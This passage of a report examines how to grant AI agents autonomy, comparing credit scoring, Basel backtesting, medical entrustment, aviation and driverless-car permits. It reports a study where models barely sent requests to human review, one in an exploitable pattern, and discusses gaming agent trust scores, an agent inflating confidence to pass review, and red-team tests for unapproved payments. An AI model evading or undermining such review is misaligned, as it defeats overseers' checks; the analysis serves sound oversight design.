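Conversely, a developer whose agent has a bad record can offer the same model under a new name. Borrowers can't easily do this because lenders ask for identifiers issued by other authorities, such as a Social Security number. The retailer therefore needs to keep two records. It should use the first, which covers the exact version, including its instructions and tools, to decide what the agent may do now. The second should cover the developer, which stays the same when versions change, and show whether it announced changes and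 whether earlier versions performed as promised.

### What counts as a default

Lenders can define default by a missed payment, such as an account 90 days overdue. Borrowers may dispute whether they owe the money, but the date and the amount are usually clear. Failure at a task often has no such definition. Even a correct payment can count as a failure if the agent skipped the identity check.

Shops also have different policies, so the same refund could be correct at one and wrong at another. A failure rate pooled across shops would therefore combine incompatible definitions of failure. A shared record would have to include what happened, such as the agent paying $60 without a photo, so that each shop could apply its own rules.

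### Copies that fail together

Many borrowers default together in a recession, but others default for personal reasons such as illness or divorce. A lender with thousands of customers can therefore predict some of its losses fairly well. But copies of one AI model share the same faults. If an update makes the refund agent misread a policy clause, it will misread that clause in every refund, and perhaps at every shop that uses the agent.

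Xu and colleagues show why a larger number of cases doesn't remove this risk. Let *q* be the chance of a shared failure, and let *A* and *B* be the average loss per refund without and with one. As the number of refunds grows, the variance of the average loss approaches

*q*(1 − *q*)(*B* − *A*)².

Suppose the agent normally gets 1% of small refunds wrong, for an average loss of $0.60 per refund. If errors are independent, the standard deviation of that average is $0.19 over 1,000 refunds and $0.02 over 100,000. If there is also a 2% chance that a faulty update raises the error rate to 20%, for an average loss of $12 per refund, the standard deviation can't fall below about $1.60, however many refunds the agent handles.

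Separate copies can also make the same choice because they see the same input. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested groups of four copies that had to decide, without communicating, whether to take part in an activity. The goal was for a third of each group to participate. When all four copies saw the same random identifier, they all chose alike in 91% of groups for GPT-6 Sol and 88% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with about 20% expected from independent choices. The models had converted the identifier into a number and compared it with one third. Copies that react alike to an irrelevant code could also react alike to a misleading order record, although the choices in this experiment weren't errors.

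The retailer can limit the damage by trying each new version on a small share of refunds before using it for the rest. An insurer that covers many shops has a harder task, because one update could produce claims from all of them at once. Xu and colleagues suggest payout limits, reinsurance, exclusions or a public backstop.

### Who bears the loss

A borrower who defaults may lose a home or a deposit and pay more for later loans. This gives people a reason to repay, and a reason not to apply if they expect to default. A model loses nothing by paying a wrong refund. If the retailer suspends the model's autonomy, the developer may lose revenue, but this gives the developer a reason to prevent errors only if it can improve the model and expects to keep the customer.

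The retailer could restore some of the incentive by contract, for example by making the developer repay half of each wrong refund. A developer that knew its agent was unreliable would then be less willing to seek autonomy for it. Accepting the contract would be better evidence than claiming 98% reliability, because it would cost the developer more if the claim were false.

### Errors that nobody sees

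Lenders observe repayment only for the loans they made, whereas the retailer finds errors mostly in the refunds it didn't trust the agent to handle, because those are the ones employees check. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) calls this the "selective labels" problem and gives the example of a child maltreatment hotline, where outcomes are available only for the cases that staff decided to pursue. Customers won't fill the retailer's gap, because they may complain about a refund they didn't get but have little reason to report one they shouldn't have got.

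Checking more low-confidence refunds doesn't help either. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that when scores determine which cases get audited, simple estimates can converge on the wrong answer even if the number of audits grows without limit. The retailer also needs to audit a random sample of the refunds it would otherwise leave unchecked. For example, it could review the 200 refunds with the lowest confidence each month and audit a random 10% of the other 800.

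| Agent's confidence | Refunds | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 200 | 60 | 60 |
| High | 800 | 80 | 2 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 280 | 62 | 80 |

Each audited refund in the second row had a one-in-ten chance of selection, so it represents ten refunds, and the two errors found represent 20. The estimated error rate is 80 in 1,000, or 8%. Dividing the errors found by the refunds checked would give 22%, which is far too high because employees mostly checked doubtful cases. Dividing them by all 1,000 refunds would give 6.2%, but that assumes every unchecked refund was correct.

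The audits cost $240 a month, and one month's estimate is rough. With two errors in 80 audits, the 95% interval for the error rate across all high-confidence refunds runs from about 0.3% to 8.7%, or from 2 to 70 errors. Even if the 80 audits found no errors, the retailer shouldn't assume a rate of zero, because that would direct all later audits elsewhere while the group's true error rate was still unknown. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which concerns errors in data labelled by AI, plans further checks as if the error rate in a group with no observed errors were 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases audited. Here that would be 3.75%.

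Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use the same weighting to adjust the review threshold automatically. Employees check every decision below a confidence threshold and a random share of those above it. Suppose the retailer spot-checks 10% and is willing to let 20% of all errors escape. Each error found below the threshold lowers it by 0.2 steps, and each error found in a spot check raises it by

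(1 − 0.1 − 0.2)/0.1 = 7 steps.

The threshold therefore stays level on average when employees find 35 errors below it for every one they find above it. Each error found above the threshold represents ten errors there, nine of which employees missed. Together with the 35 below, that makes 45 errors, and the nine missed are the intended 20%.

This method doesn't need calibrated confidence, and its guarantee holds even if the agent's behaviour changes in response to earlier audits. If the confidence figures are poor, the retailer pays for more reviews but doesn't let a larger share of errors through. The guarantee assumes that employees catch every error in the cases they check, and it is weak when errors are rare. With the 10% spot check and a step size of 0.01, the share of errors that escape is within 110/*n* of the target, where *n* is now the expected number of errors. An agent that makes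 80 errors a month would be within about 11 percentage points of the target after a year, but the guarantee would be worthless for large refunds if only six a year were wrong.

The agent shouldn't choose the sample for human review. Ezaki and colleagues told four models to send about 1% of customer requests to human review at random. In a test with 1,008 requests, Gemini 3.8 Flash selected none, Claude Sonnet 5 two and GPT-6 Luna four. GPT-6 Sol selected nine, close to the target, but chose mainly by the requests' identifiers. In a repeat with new requests, it selected 17 of the 18 with identifiers in the lowest 1% of the range, and none of the other 990. A fraudster who knew this and could influence the identifiers could avoid review. When the researchers supplied a random number with each request, all four models followed it almost perfectly, though only six of the numbers called for a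 review. The retailer's software could make the selection instead.

### Systems without a record

New borrowers face a similar gap. More than 32 million US adults have no conventional credit score, according to *Presumption of Creditworthiness*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*. They need a record to get the credit that would build one. One way to start is with a secured card, for which the customer pays a deposit equal to the credit limit. The lender risks little, and the customer's payments create a record.

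A new refund agent could start the same way. Suppose the retailer caps it at $300 a day and audits each day's refunds within a week. The agent could wrongly pay at most 7 × $300 = $2,100 before the first audit, so a $2,100 deposit from the developer would cover the loss. At $60 each, the cap allows five refunds a day, and auditing all of them costs $15 a day. The agent could complete the earlier test of 59 error-free small refunds in 12 days. Unlike card payments, the refunds produce evidence only if somebody checks them.

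The article mainly criticises credit scoring for treating people with no credit history like people with a poor one, although a significant number of those with no history are very likely to repay. Lenders then overcharge good customers or turn them away, and costly loans make default more likely. A retailer that accepted only agents with a high outside score would make a similar mistake, excluding capable newcomers and favouring established developers whose agents had simply been in use for longer. Deposits can also exclude capable agents, since a large developer can afford a deposit more easily than a small developer with a better product.

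The article proposes reversing the burden of proof and presuming that people without a score are creditworthy, for example by having lenders give them first-time credit on terms close to those for customers with very good scores. This suits people better than agents, because a person can enter the credit market for the first time only once, while a developer could register a new agent whenever the old one's record turned bad. Unlike a lender, the retailer can also test a newcomer before trusting it with any money. A missing record is therefore a reason to run a test, which the retailer can offer to any developer without presuming anything about the result.

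### AGTP-TRUST, a credit score for agents

*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (AGTP-TRUST; Hood, 2026) takes the comparison with credit bureaus further. AGTP-TRUST is part of a proposed internet protocol for AI agents. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that a person can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF has not adopted it. The current version, dated October 30, 2026, expires in May 2027 and describes parts of its method as placeholders.

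Under the proposal, each agent would have a lasting identifier, a tier that reflects how well its identity has been verified, and a trust score from 0 to 1. Credit bureaus or new companies would calculate the scores with their own formulas, and whoever dealt with the agent would decide what a given score permits. New agents would start between 0.40 and 0.60, a range the proposal treats as neutral, which partly answers the criticism about missing records. Hood also recommends giving no weight to an agent's claims about its own properties.

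The score's main weakness for the retailer is that the part based on an agent's history counts breaches of its permissions and budget, appropriate referrals to a higher authority, rejected confirmations and time in service, but not whether the agent did its tasks correctly. A refund agent that misread the returns policy but stayed within its permissions could have a clean history. A score of 0.78 is also not a 78% success rate. Regulation B's conditions would require evidence that higher scores go with fewer failures. The draft sets no such test, so the retailer would have to compare the scores with its own audited refunds.

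The data would come from signed activity records, other agents and outside attestations. A signature can prove who issued a record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are true. Mistakes are likely even in a mature system. *Presumption of Creditworthiness* cites a 2021 Consumer Reports investigation in which more than a third of consumers found errors in their credit reports. Hood mentions that bureaus could bring dispute processes to agent scoring, but the draft doesn't establish one. A developer with a wrongly low score, or a shop that thought a score was too high, would depend on the provider's own procedure.

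A developer could game such a score without forging anything. If its agent had fallen to 0.20, the developer could register it again and return it to the neutral band, unless the provider also tracked the owner. The developer could also register spare agents early and leave them idle to accumulate time in service, or instruct an agent to refer easy cases so that its referrals looked responsible. It could even replace the model and keep the old score, since the scoring guidance has no rule for that. Hood's safeguards, observable evidence and published methods, work better against false claims than against behaviour designed to raise a score.

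Hood recommends that a score be no more than 30 seconds old when it supports a financial transaction. However, recalculating a score doesn't add new evidence. If nobody has audited a refund since the model changed, recalculating won't reveal the change.

### The Agentic Risk Standard, a promise of compensation

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), which would compensate users when agents fail at delegated jobs instead of scoring the agents. A third party holds the agent's fee in escrow until an evaluator confirms that the agent did the job. If the agent must handle the user's money before then, an underwriter can guarantee that money for a premium, and may require the agent's provider to post collateral.

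In one example, a user wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. The fee is $2, the premium is $0.20 and the provider's collateral is $1. If the exchange fails in a way the policy covers, the provider can lose its collateral, and the underwriter reimburses the user up to the agreed limit. This financial guarantee can support a form of autonomy when a software assistant acts for the user. The underwriter's approval can then replace the user's for releasing the money, although the user still has to accept the premium.

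Some losses caused by agents may already be insured, even though nobody has priced them. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), most of the risk from agents falls under existing cyber and liability policies that don't mention it. Fortune (2026) therefore probably overstated the problem when it introduced the proposal by writing that nobody currently has to repay a user whose agent makes a disastrous trade.

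Pricing them requires the same evidence as the retailer's own decision. In the researchers' model, if a job puts *M* dollars at risk, the collateral is *D* and the estimated chance of failure is *p*, the premium is

*p* × (*M* − *D*) × (1 + λ),

where λ is the underwriter's margin. Suppose a large refund puts $300 at risk, the collateral is $75 and the margin is 20%. With a 2% chance of error, the premium is $5.40, so the retailer would do better to pay $3 for a review. With a 1% chance it is $2.70, and insurance is slightly cheaper. Somebody still has to establish whether the error rate is 1% or 2%.

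Hua and colleagues tested the design in a simulation of 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. Users' losses fell by 61% when the underwriter charged no margin and by 24% when the margin doubled the premium. These figures leave out the premiums, so users paid for part of the reduction in advance. The underwriter ran a deficit of $1,412 with no margin and a surplus of $3,419 with a 10% margin. A premium without a margin should break even on average in this model, so the deficit may be bad luck in a single run, but an underwriter would still need reserves to cover it. When the underwriter recognised none of the risky jobs, premiums were so low that 82% of jobs were covered, and it lost $67,483.

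The simulation leaves out two of the problems that make AI different from lending. Its jobs fail independently, so no faulty update causes thousands of claims at once, and the true outcome of every job becomes known. Hua and colleagues consider risk estimation, not the payment mechanism, the main obstacle, and early results suggest that estimating risk is hard. On 5,000 records of software agents at work, Xu and colleagues' interpretable risk score had an AUROC of 0.64, and a trained model that used the sequence of tool calls reached 0.68.

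Under ARS, the provider submits evidence of what its agent did, such as a bank receipt, and the evaluator compares it with the signed agreement. The user can file a claim, and an arbiter can settle disputes. This process is clearer than AGTP-TRUST's, but it depends on an evaluator independent of the provider and an agreement that defines failure well. A provider could define failure so narrowly that few errors qualify, and a dishonest user could claim for a loss that never happened. Some harms also have no agreed price. Hua and colleagues mention privacy violations and defamation, and in the retailer's case another example could be the agent's rejection of a customer's valid claim.

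Compensation can also weaken the retailer's reason to check refunds. If the developer or an underwriter repays half of each wrong small refund, the retailer's own loss falls from $60 to $30, and it skips a review when confidence is above 90% rather than 95%. With full repayment, it would save money by reviewing nothing. An underwriter would therefore have to make random audits a condition of coverage, and would need their results to set the next premium.

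## How do other fields decide who may act unsupervised?

Like lenders, decision-makers in other fields have to judge applicants that know more about themselves than anyone else does. Banking supervisors decide whether a bank may calculate risk with its own models, and senior doctors decide which procedures a trainee may do alone. Aviation authorities decide how far from an airport a twin-engine aircraft may fly, and state agencies decide whether a car may drive with nobody at the wheel. In all four fields, the applicant supplies part of the evidence.

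### Banks' predictions of trading losses

Regulators require banks that trade shares, bonds and currencies to hold capital, mostly shareholders' money, to absorb losses when prices move against them. Since the late 1990s, banks have been able to calculate this requirement with their own risk models if their supervisor approves. A lower risk estimate lets a bank hold less capital, so the bank benefits from underestimating its risk.

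The check on this comes from the Basle (now Basel) Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The committee consists of central banks and supervisors, and its standards take effect when countries write them into their own rules. Each day, the bank's model produces a "value at risk", an amount that the trading loss should exceed on only 1% of days. Every quarter, the bank counts the days with larger losses, called exceptions, over the past 250 trading days (about a year). An accurate model produces 2.5 exceptions on average.

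The number of exceptions determines a multiplier for the capital requirement. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the committee's figures, compare an accurate model with one whose estimates cover the loss on only 97% of days.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier in 1996 | Chance for an accurate model | Chance for a 97% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
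| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 3.40 to 3.85 | 10.8% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 0.03% | 22.1% |

If daily results follow a normal distribution, the 97% model's risk figures would have to rise by nearly 25% to reach the 99% standard. But no single cut-off reliably separates that model from an accurate one. A limit of five exceptions would reject an accurate model about one year in nine, while a limit of ten would accept the 97% model in 78% of years. The committee therefore created a middle zone, in which the bank's capital requirement rises unless the bank can show that its model is sound.

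The surcharge works much like recalibration. A model with five exceptions in 250 days appears to cover 98% of days. Under a normal distribution, its estimates would have to be about 1.14 times as large to cover 99%. Multiplying the base multiplier of 3 by 1.14 gives about 3.4, the multiplier for five exceptions. The bank can keep using its model, but the supervisor corrects for the apparent error.

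The bank can also explain its exceptions. A programming error counts heavily against it, while a sudden rise in market volatility may not, because nearly every model would have failed to predict it. In the red zone, the increase is automatic except in extraordinary circumstances, such as an abrupt change in the markets that causes several exceptions at once.

The bank does much of the checking itself. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), for example, US institutions counted their own exceptions each quarter. That count is a self-report, but it depends on daily trading results, which the risk model doesn't produce. A bank that wanted to hide a large loss would have to falsify those results as well.

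### What later Basel rules changed

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, in the version effective from January 2023, keeps the three zones but renames yellow to amber. The multiplier is 1.50 in the green zone, 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone and 2.00 in the red zone. The multiplier now applies to a different measure of risk, but the surcharges are almost the same in proportion as before, at 13% for five exceptions and 33% for ten or more.

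The larger change is that each trading desk now has to qualify separately, so a good record in currency trading can't offset a bad one in corporate bonds. A desk loses permission to use the bank's model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. It must then use a standard formula, which usually depends less on the bank's own judgement.

The limit of 12 is generous. According to the committee's 1996 figures, a desk whose model covered only 95% of days would stay within the limit 52% of the time, if exceptions were independent. But each desk also has to pass a second test, which compares the daily profits and losses from its risk model with those from the bank's main pricing systems for the same positions. If the correlation between the two falls below 0.7, or their distributions differ too much, the desk loses its permission even if it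 had no exceptions. To regain it, the desk has to reach the green zone on the second test and meet the limits on exceptions over the past 12 months.

A day with missing figures also counts as an exception. Otherwise, a bank could improve its record by failing to produce a number on a bad day. The retailer could likewise count a refund as wrong if the agent's activity log is missing. It could also copy the middle zone by halving the agent's daily limit and asking the developer for an explanation after a handful of errors, instead of choosing only between full autonomy and suspension.

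### Banks' estimates of default risk

Banks also use their own models to estimate the chance that a borrower will default within a year. Since 2007, the international standard Basel II has let these estimates determine how much capital a bank must hold against its loans. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies what happened in Germany when the estimates began to affect the requirement.

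Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, 45 adopted the new approach. Supervisors approved each bank's models one loan portfolio at a time, and the bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years. So for several years, a bank estimated the chance of default for all these loans, but its capital requirements depended on those estimates for only some of them. Since the chance of default depends on the borrower rather than the loan, two banks that lent to the same firm should have arrived at similar estimates.

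For the same firm in the same year, estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected the bank's capital. For a typical borrower, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

| Loans by the 45 banks, 2008 to 2012 | Estimate affects capital | Estimate doesn't affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
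| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The financial crisis can't easily explain the gap, because the same banks' estimates for their other loans matched actual defaults in 2008 and were slightly too high in the following years. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew about the risk. Behn and colleagues calculate that basing required capital on actual default rates would have raised it by €34.7 billion, or 76%, for the first group.

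The underestimates were also largest where banks had the most to gain. They were greater for low-risk firms, where a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital. Banks with little capital to spare also gave lower estimates than other banks did for the same firm.

This is close to the experiment suggested earlier, in which the refund agent would rate the same refunds with and without payment at stake. The German result shows that such a gap can develop without anyone changing a number by hand. When a bank moved an existing loan to the new approach, its estimate did not change significantly. The bias was greater for loans made after the reform. In 2010, banks underestimated defaults on loans from the first year of the new rules by about one percentage point more than on loans from the year before. Behn and colleagues argue that banks used the discretion they had, but they do not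 allege fraud, and they acknowledge that other explanations are possible.

The approved models were also better than the others at separating firms that would default from firms that wouldn't. A supervisor who checked only how well the models ranked firms by risk would have been reassured, even though their estimates were too low.

Banks have the same incentive with trading models, but errors in those models show up sooner. Suppose a bank has 1,000 borrowers with a true 0.38% chance of default, the median in the German data, and reports a figure 25% lower. It then predicts 2.9 defaults a year instead of 3.8, a difference that chance could easily hide for years. A trading model estimates, 250 times a year, a loss so large that it should occur on only one day in a hundred, so a serious error is much more likely to show up.

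The largest US banks calculate their required capital both with a standard formula and with their own models, and the stricter result applies. In 2026, US regulators proposed replacing the model-based calculation with a more standardised one, according to a law firm's summary, Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* dates the proposals to March 19. They set no deadline for banks to comply, as Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) reported in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*.

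### Doctors in training

Trainee doctors learn by treating patients, so hospitals can't wait until they are fully trained before letting them do it. Supervisors instead reduce supervision one task at a time. Medical educators call each decision about how much supervision a trainee needs for a task an entrustment decision. Under a scheme that the Dutch educationalist Olle ten Cate introduced in 2005, a trainee first watches a task, then does it with a supervisor in the room, then with one close by, then alone, and finally supervises others. The same trainee may insert a drip alone but need a senior doctor present to drain fluid from a patient's chest.

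Supervisors make some of these decisions on the spot, for example when a trainee offers to handle an admission at night. A committee makes the formal ones after several assessors have watched the trainee work. Either way, the permission covers a named task at a given level of supervision, much like a grant of autonomy to an AI agent. Supervisors can withdraw the trainee's permission in the middle of a procedure.

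Trainees' statements carry some weight. *Point-of-Care Assessment of Medical Trainee Competence for Independent Clinical Work* (Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues, 2008) found that supervisors considered a trainee's conscientiousness, truthfulness and awareness of their own limits, as well as their knowledge and skill. A trainee who admits to not having examined a patient is easier to trust with the next one. Supervisors also double-checked what trainees told them, for instance by examining patients themselves.

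A doctor's confidence in their own skill is much weaker evidence. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 studies that compared doctors' self-ratings with an outside measure, such as an exam, a simulated patient or a supervisor's rating. Of the 20 comparisons in these studies, 13 showed little or no relationship, or an inverse one, and seven showed a positive one.

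One study asked 93 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants how confident they were about injecting a knee joint, then watched them do it on a model. The more confident ones did slightly worse (correlation −0.25). In another study, 12 trainees rated how they had handled a simulated patient with suspected dementia. They agreed with observers on six of seven general ratings, but on none of the 17 specific items, such as whether they had carried out a particular step. The specific items matter more to a supervisor who wants to know what went wrong.

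The positive results show that self-assessment is sometimes useful. Doctors who felt more comfortable about diagnosing smallpox did better on written cases and photographs. But in another study, primary care doctors who considered themselves most sensitive to hidden emotions were less accurate at recognising depression and anxiety.

Several studies found that the least skilled assessed themselves least accurately. Some of this pattern would appear even if everyone guessed equally badly, because someone at the bottom of a scale can only err upwards. Most of the studies Davis and colleagues reviewed were small and used volunteers, and only one reported that its assessor was unaware of the self-ratings. The skills also varied too much for the results to be combined in one estimate. None of the studies tested whether self-ratings would improve an entrustment decision.

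Later evidence is consistent with this but limited. *Does general experience affect self assessment* compared experienced clinicians with postgraduate trainees before and after a workshop on a practical procedure. Beforehand, confidence did not correlate significantly with tested skill in either group (0.25 for the experienced clinicians and 0.15 for the trainees). Afterwards, the correlation was 0.60 for the experienced clinicians, but the increase was not statistically significant. Judging from the reported statistics, each group had only about 15 people. Practice with feedback may make self-assessment more accurate, but this study is too small to establish that.

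Medicine relies more on self-assessment once a doctor has qualified. Davis and colleagues worried that practising doctors largely chose their own further training, which works only if doctors know their own weaknesses. Davis and colleagues recommended more outside assessment, especially for licensing and recertification.

### Twin-engine aircraft far from an airport

A twin-engine aircraft can fly safely on one engine, but it then has to land at the nearest suitable airport. US rules have long kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at single-engine speed. Since 1985, airlines have been able to get approval to fly farther away, first up to 120 minutes and later 180 minutes or more. Flights approved for these longer distances are called extended-range twin-engine operations, or ETOPS.

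The aviation authority has to approve the combination of aircraft and engine, and separately the airline that will fly it. The first approval depends mainly on how often the engines have shut down in flight across all the airlines that use them. The usual limit is 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for 120-minute approval, 0.02 for 180 minutes and 0.01 beyond that.

At a rate of 0.02, an engine shuts down about once in 50,000 hours. If one engine has already failed, the chance that the other also fails during a three-hour diversion is 3/50,000, or about 1 in 17,000. This assumes that the failures are independent, and the second part of the approval is partly meant to make that assumption reasonable. In 1983, mechanics at Eastern Air Lines left oil seals off all three engines of a Lockheed TriStar. All three engines lost oil. The crew shut one down, and after the other two failed, they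 restarted the first and landed in Miami. Even an excellent engine record doesn't protect against a maintenance error repeated on every engine, so airlines with ETOPS approval avoid having the same mechanic do the same work on both engines during one visit. They also have to monitor oil consumption, train their crews for diversions and check the aircraft before each long flight.

Under the 2007 US rule, the standard route requires the worldwide fleet to have accumulated 250,000 engine-hours, which would include about five shutdowns at a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours. A new aircraft has no service record, but the Boeing 777 received approval for 180 minutes when it entered service in 1995. Boeing and the engine maker had instead analysed what caused shutdowns on earlier aircraft, shown how the new design avoided each cause, and put the engine and aircraft through extended tests.

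The current version of this route includes a ground test of 3,000 simulated flights. Under the error-free formula used for refunds, showing with 95% confidence that the shutdown rate is below 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours would take about 150,000 engine-hours without a shutdown. Even if each simulated flight counted as ten hours, the test would supply only a fifth of that. The approval therefore depends heavily on the argument that engineers know why engines fail and have dealt with the causes. That argument is stronger for engines than for AI models, because investigators can take a failed engine apart, find the part that cracked and check whether the new design has the same weakness.

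The manufacturer writes most of this analysis, but the authority's engineers can examine it and watch the tests. Once the aircraft is in service, the manufacturer must track and fix problems, and airlines must report engine shutdowns. If the shutdown rate rises, the authority can demand changes, shorten the permitted distance or withdraw the approval. An airline would find it hard to conceal a shutdown, since it usually involves a diversion, air traffic controllers and passengers.

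### Driverless cars

Nobody could make a similar argument from design for the first driverless cars, so people looked at mileage instead. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how many miles would be enough. US drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars had a lower rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to do that. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

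Those figures were a good argument against relying on test drives alone, but commercial fleets have since grown well beyond the 100 cars they assumed. Waymo, a sister company of Google, reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. At the human rate, that distance would involve about 1.4 deaths, which is still too few for a useful comparison. Injuries are much more common, so injury rates can be compared after fewer miles.

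Waymo's own researchers published the best-known comparison. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) analysed 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's cars and estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Waymo supplied the mileage and crash reports, and its researchers chose how to calculate the human rate. That choice affects the estimate because people often don't report minor crashes and because crash rates differ between city streets and motorways.

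Insurance claims are a partial check, because the people who file them don't work for the company. A 2024 study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found two injury claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving, where human drivers would have produced about 26. The study isn't fully independent, because some of its authors were from Waymo.

Outside records can also reveal problems that a crash rate misses. In the autumn of 2025, the Austin, Texas, school district reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its stopped school buses, some of them after Waymo had changed its software to prevent this. Passing a stopped school bus is dangerous even if no crash follows. Waymo recalled the software that December. The crash studies and the bus reports can both be right, because a car may be safer than a human driver on average and still repeatedly mishandle one kind of situation, like the refund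 agent that always gets gift cards wrong.

US federal law does not require a safety approval before a company puts a driverless car on the road, so permission depends largely on the states. In 2025, California required separate permits to test with a safety driver, to test without one and to offer the cars for public use. Each permit was limited to certain roads, speeds and weather conditions. The company itself certified that its cars could operate safely within those limits, and had to report collisions. A second agency decided whether the company could charge passengers.

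The weakness of this arrangement became clear in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, then pulled over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first accounts to regulators left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month because it considered the cars dangerous and believed Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with the federal road safety agency and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. The car had recorded the dragging on video, so regulators could check the company's account against evidence other than its own statements.

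### How far each field accepts self-report

| | What the applicant reports | Who checks it | What the permission covers | What narrows or ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' trading models | Daily risk estimates and the number of exceptions | The supervisor, against trading results | Capital calculations for particular trading desks | Too many exceptions, or a poor match with the bank's pricing systems |
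| Doctors in training | What they did, and when they need help | Senior doctors who watch them work | One task at one level of supervision | Poor work, or a supervisor who steps in |
| Twin-engine aircraft | Design analysis, test results and engine shutdowns | The aviation authority | A maximum distance for one aircraft type and one airline | More shutdowns, or poor maintenance |
| Driverless cars | Readiness, mileage and collisions | State and federal agencies, with some evidence from insurers and the public | Certain roads and conditions | Unsafe driving, or misleading reports |

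In all four fields, the permission is narrow and somebody can reduce it without withdrawing it. None treats an applicant's confidence as enough. They do accept the applicant's account of events, because other people or records can contradict it, and they accept an admission of trouble more readily than a claim of skill.

Fields differ most in what they accept before there is a track record. Aviation authorities let a new aircraft fly long routes based on an analysis they can inspect and a theory of failure supported by decades of engine repairs. California accepted a company's certificate for self-driving cars, which had no such theory behind them, but limited where they could go. Supervisors of trading models require a year of results. Trainee doctors can start with almost no record because a supervisor is in the room.

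The German loans show self-report at its most dangerous, because the bank's estimate directly reduced its costs and defaults were too rare to expose a modest bias quickly. Banks have the same incentive with their trading models, but a year of daily results and a surcharge limit its effect. A retailer could face both situations with the same refund agent. If the agent's confidence rose to get past the review threshold, the retailer would soon notice with 1,000 small refunds a month, but might not notice for a year with 50 large ones a month.

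## What evidence do current proposals and rules for AI require?

Most proposals for granting autonomy to AI agents require evidence from sources other than the agent. They differ in what that evidence must show, and the most detailed proposals have barely been tried. Developers already hold back models that do badly in tests, but they set the pass marks themselves. Laws on AI mostly require human oversight, record-keeping and audits.

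### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose a digital document, the autonomy certificate, that states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. It uses their five levels, which run from the user as operator to the user as observer. A developer would obtain and keep one as follows:

1. The developer writes an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent acts at a particular level and no higher.
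2. It submits the case to an outside body, along with a working copy of the agent set up privately for testing. The body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company.
3. The outside body runs its own private tests to see whether the agent behaves as the case describes.
4. If it does, the body issues a certificate for that level. If not, it asks for a revised agent or a revised case.
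5. The developer stores the certificate with the agent's metadata, where other developers and other agents can read it.
6. If the model, prompts, tools or operating environment change, the developer has to go through the procedure again. A minor change could get a quicker review.

Suppose the refund agent's developer applies for the approver level, claiming that the agent always asks for approval before it pays a large refund. The developer's case could include logs of the agent stopping to ask. The assessor would then try to get the agent to pay without asking, perhaps by posing as a customer who insists that a manager has already agreed. If the agent still asks every time, it gets the certificate.

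That would show that the agent acts at the approver level and no higher, but not that it is reliable there. An agent that asked before every large refund but proposed the wrong amount half the time would still qualify. Feng and colleagues contrast the autonomy case with a safety case, which argues that a system is safe in a given setting. An autonomy case can support a safety case, because an agent that dependably stops for advice gives people a chance to catch its mistakes.

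A lower level of autonomy doesn't always mean less risk. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money alone with one that needs a single approval first. If users readily give that approval, the two agents are about equally risky.

Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If its accuracy reaches a chosen threshold, it counts as level 5. Otherwise a standby user, who may be a person or another AI system, gives approvals in the second round, advice in the third, and so on until the agent reaches the threshold. The least help the agent needs to reach it determines the level. Placing an agent at level 1 takes five rounds, so an assessor might start from a guessed level and work up or down.

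This test partly undermines the distinction that the certificate depends on, because it measures how much help an agent needs to do well, while the certificate is about how far the agent will go without permission. A careless refund agent that never asked anyone and often paid the wrong amount would fail the first round, and might end up with a lower level than a careful agent that needed no help. The careless agent would be the bigger risk to the retailer. The private tests in step 3 are closer to what a certificate needs, because the assessor can look for cases where the agent acts when it should have asked.

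Autonomy certificates remain a proposal. Feng and colleagues report no trial of the procedure, and they leave the accuracy threshold open.

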